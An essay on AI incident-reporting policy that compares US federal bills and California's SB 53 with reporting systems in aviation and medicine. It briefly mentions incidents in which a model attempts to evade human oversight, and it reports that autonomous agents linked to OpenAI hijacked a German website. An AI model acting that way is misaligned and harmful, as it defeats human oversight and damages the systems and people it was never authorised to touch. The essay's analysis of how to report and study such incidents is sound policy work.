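Reporting would be voluntary under H.R. 9333, a bill in the US Congress. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a programme in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would collect reports of AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. NIST would also support common definitions and a national database. According to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), three representatives introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 and it went to the Science Committee. It is not law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

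A rival bill, H.R. 9477, would make reporting compulsory. According to PYMNTS, AI companies would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. The bill also responds to the problem McGregor describes. If a developer created material only to prepare a report, nobody could use it against that developer in court, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Plaintiffs could presumably still use ordinary logs and emails, which seems a reasonable compromise.

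### What aviation and medicine suggest

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that anyone designing a system has to make:

1. whether the goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable;
2. who sends reports and who receives them;
3. whether to collect safety, security or rights incidents;
4. whether to include hazards and near misses or only actual harm;
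5. whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
6. whether reporters stay anonymous;
7. what happens after a report arrives.

People speak more freely when a report cannot lead to punishment, but a regulator that wants to hold companies to account needs names and the power to act. Few reporting systems are good at both encouraging openness and holding companies to account, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need more than one system.

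American aviation has several laws that require companies to report incidents. For example, airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. Pilots and other staff can also voluntarily report problems to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

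One objection to the new AI laws is that they set their reporting thresholds too high. Arnold and Llerena argue that a government would already know about an event that killed dozens of people, so requiring a report adds little. The most useful cases may also be those where nothing terrible happened. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. The usual defence of a high threshold is that a low one would flood officials with trivial reports. Aviation avoids much of that problem by requiring reports of serious accidents and inviting reports of the rest. Legislators could also widen the definition of a reportable incident without burdening companies much if the reports were short, like California's.

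Voluntary reporting does not always work. When American railways copied the NASA system, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, so H.R. 9333 could also attract few participants.

Confidentiality is easier to defend than high reporting thresholds. Without it, companies might write as little as the law allows, and details of a security flaw could help attackers. But NASA regularly issues warnings about hazards while keeping secret the identities of the people who report them. California and New York could publish lessons in the same way, since engineers would learn almost nothing from a yearly summary that only counts incidents by category.

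A third objection is that companies decide for themselves whether an incident qualifies. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that responded to vague rules by denying that defects were safety problems, including one that later recalled cars for the same faults. Companies can also exploit precise rules. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

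Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports would not show whether companies are complying, because it could mean that nothing reportable had happened or that companies had judged every case in their own favour. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that feared a large lawsuit might risk the penalty rather than report an incident.

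Medicine and aviation deal with this partly by collecting reports from several groups. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US regulator's central database for drugs and medical devices, because the law requires them to. MedWatch also has forms for other groups. For collisions between aircraft and wildlife, at least ten sources supplement the main reporting system, and one study estimated that 91% of collisions were reported.

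In California, members of the public can submit incidents through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Few members of the public could show that an incident met the law's definition, since the evidence is usually on the developer's servers.

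Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a first step that lets companies design their own safeguards while officials check their claims. They acknowledge that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The approach is sensible if the checking develops, but officials can check little with a four-item report.

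### What companies do not see or do not count

Even if every company obeyed these laws, journalists would still be the main source of information about many harms. A developer may never learn that a lender used its model to turn down applicants unfairly, or that a student slowly came to depend on its chatbot. Victims seldom go to the authorities. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency.

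Reporters also find events that companies know about but have not made public. In September 2026, Mission Local relayed a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an earlier incident in May, when autonomous agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

A second, independent record would also help to estimate how many incidents both records miss. Suppose companies report 40 incidents to a government, journalists find 30, and 20 appear in both lists. The official list then contains two thirds of the incidents that journalists found. If it also contains two thirds of all incidents, the true total is 40 ÷ ⅔ = 60, of which 10 are in neither list. The estimate would be too low if companies tended to report whatever the press had already uncovered. It also requires matching individual incidents between the two lists, which outsiders cannot do with an anonymised summary.
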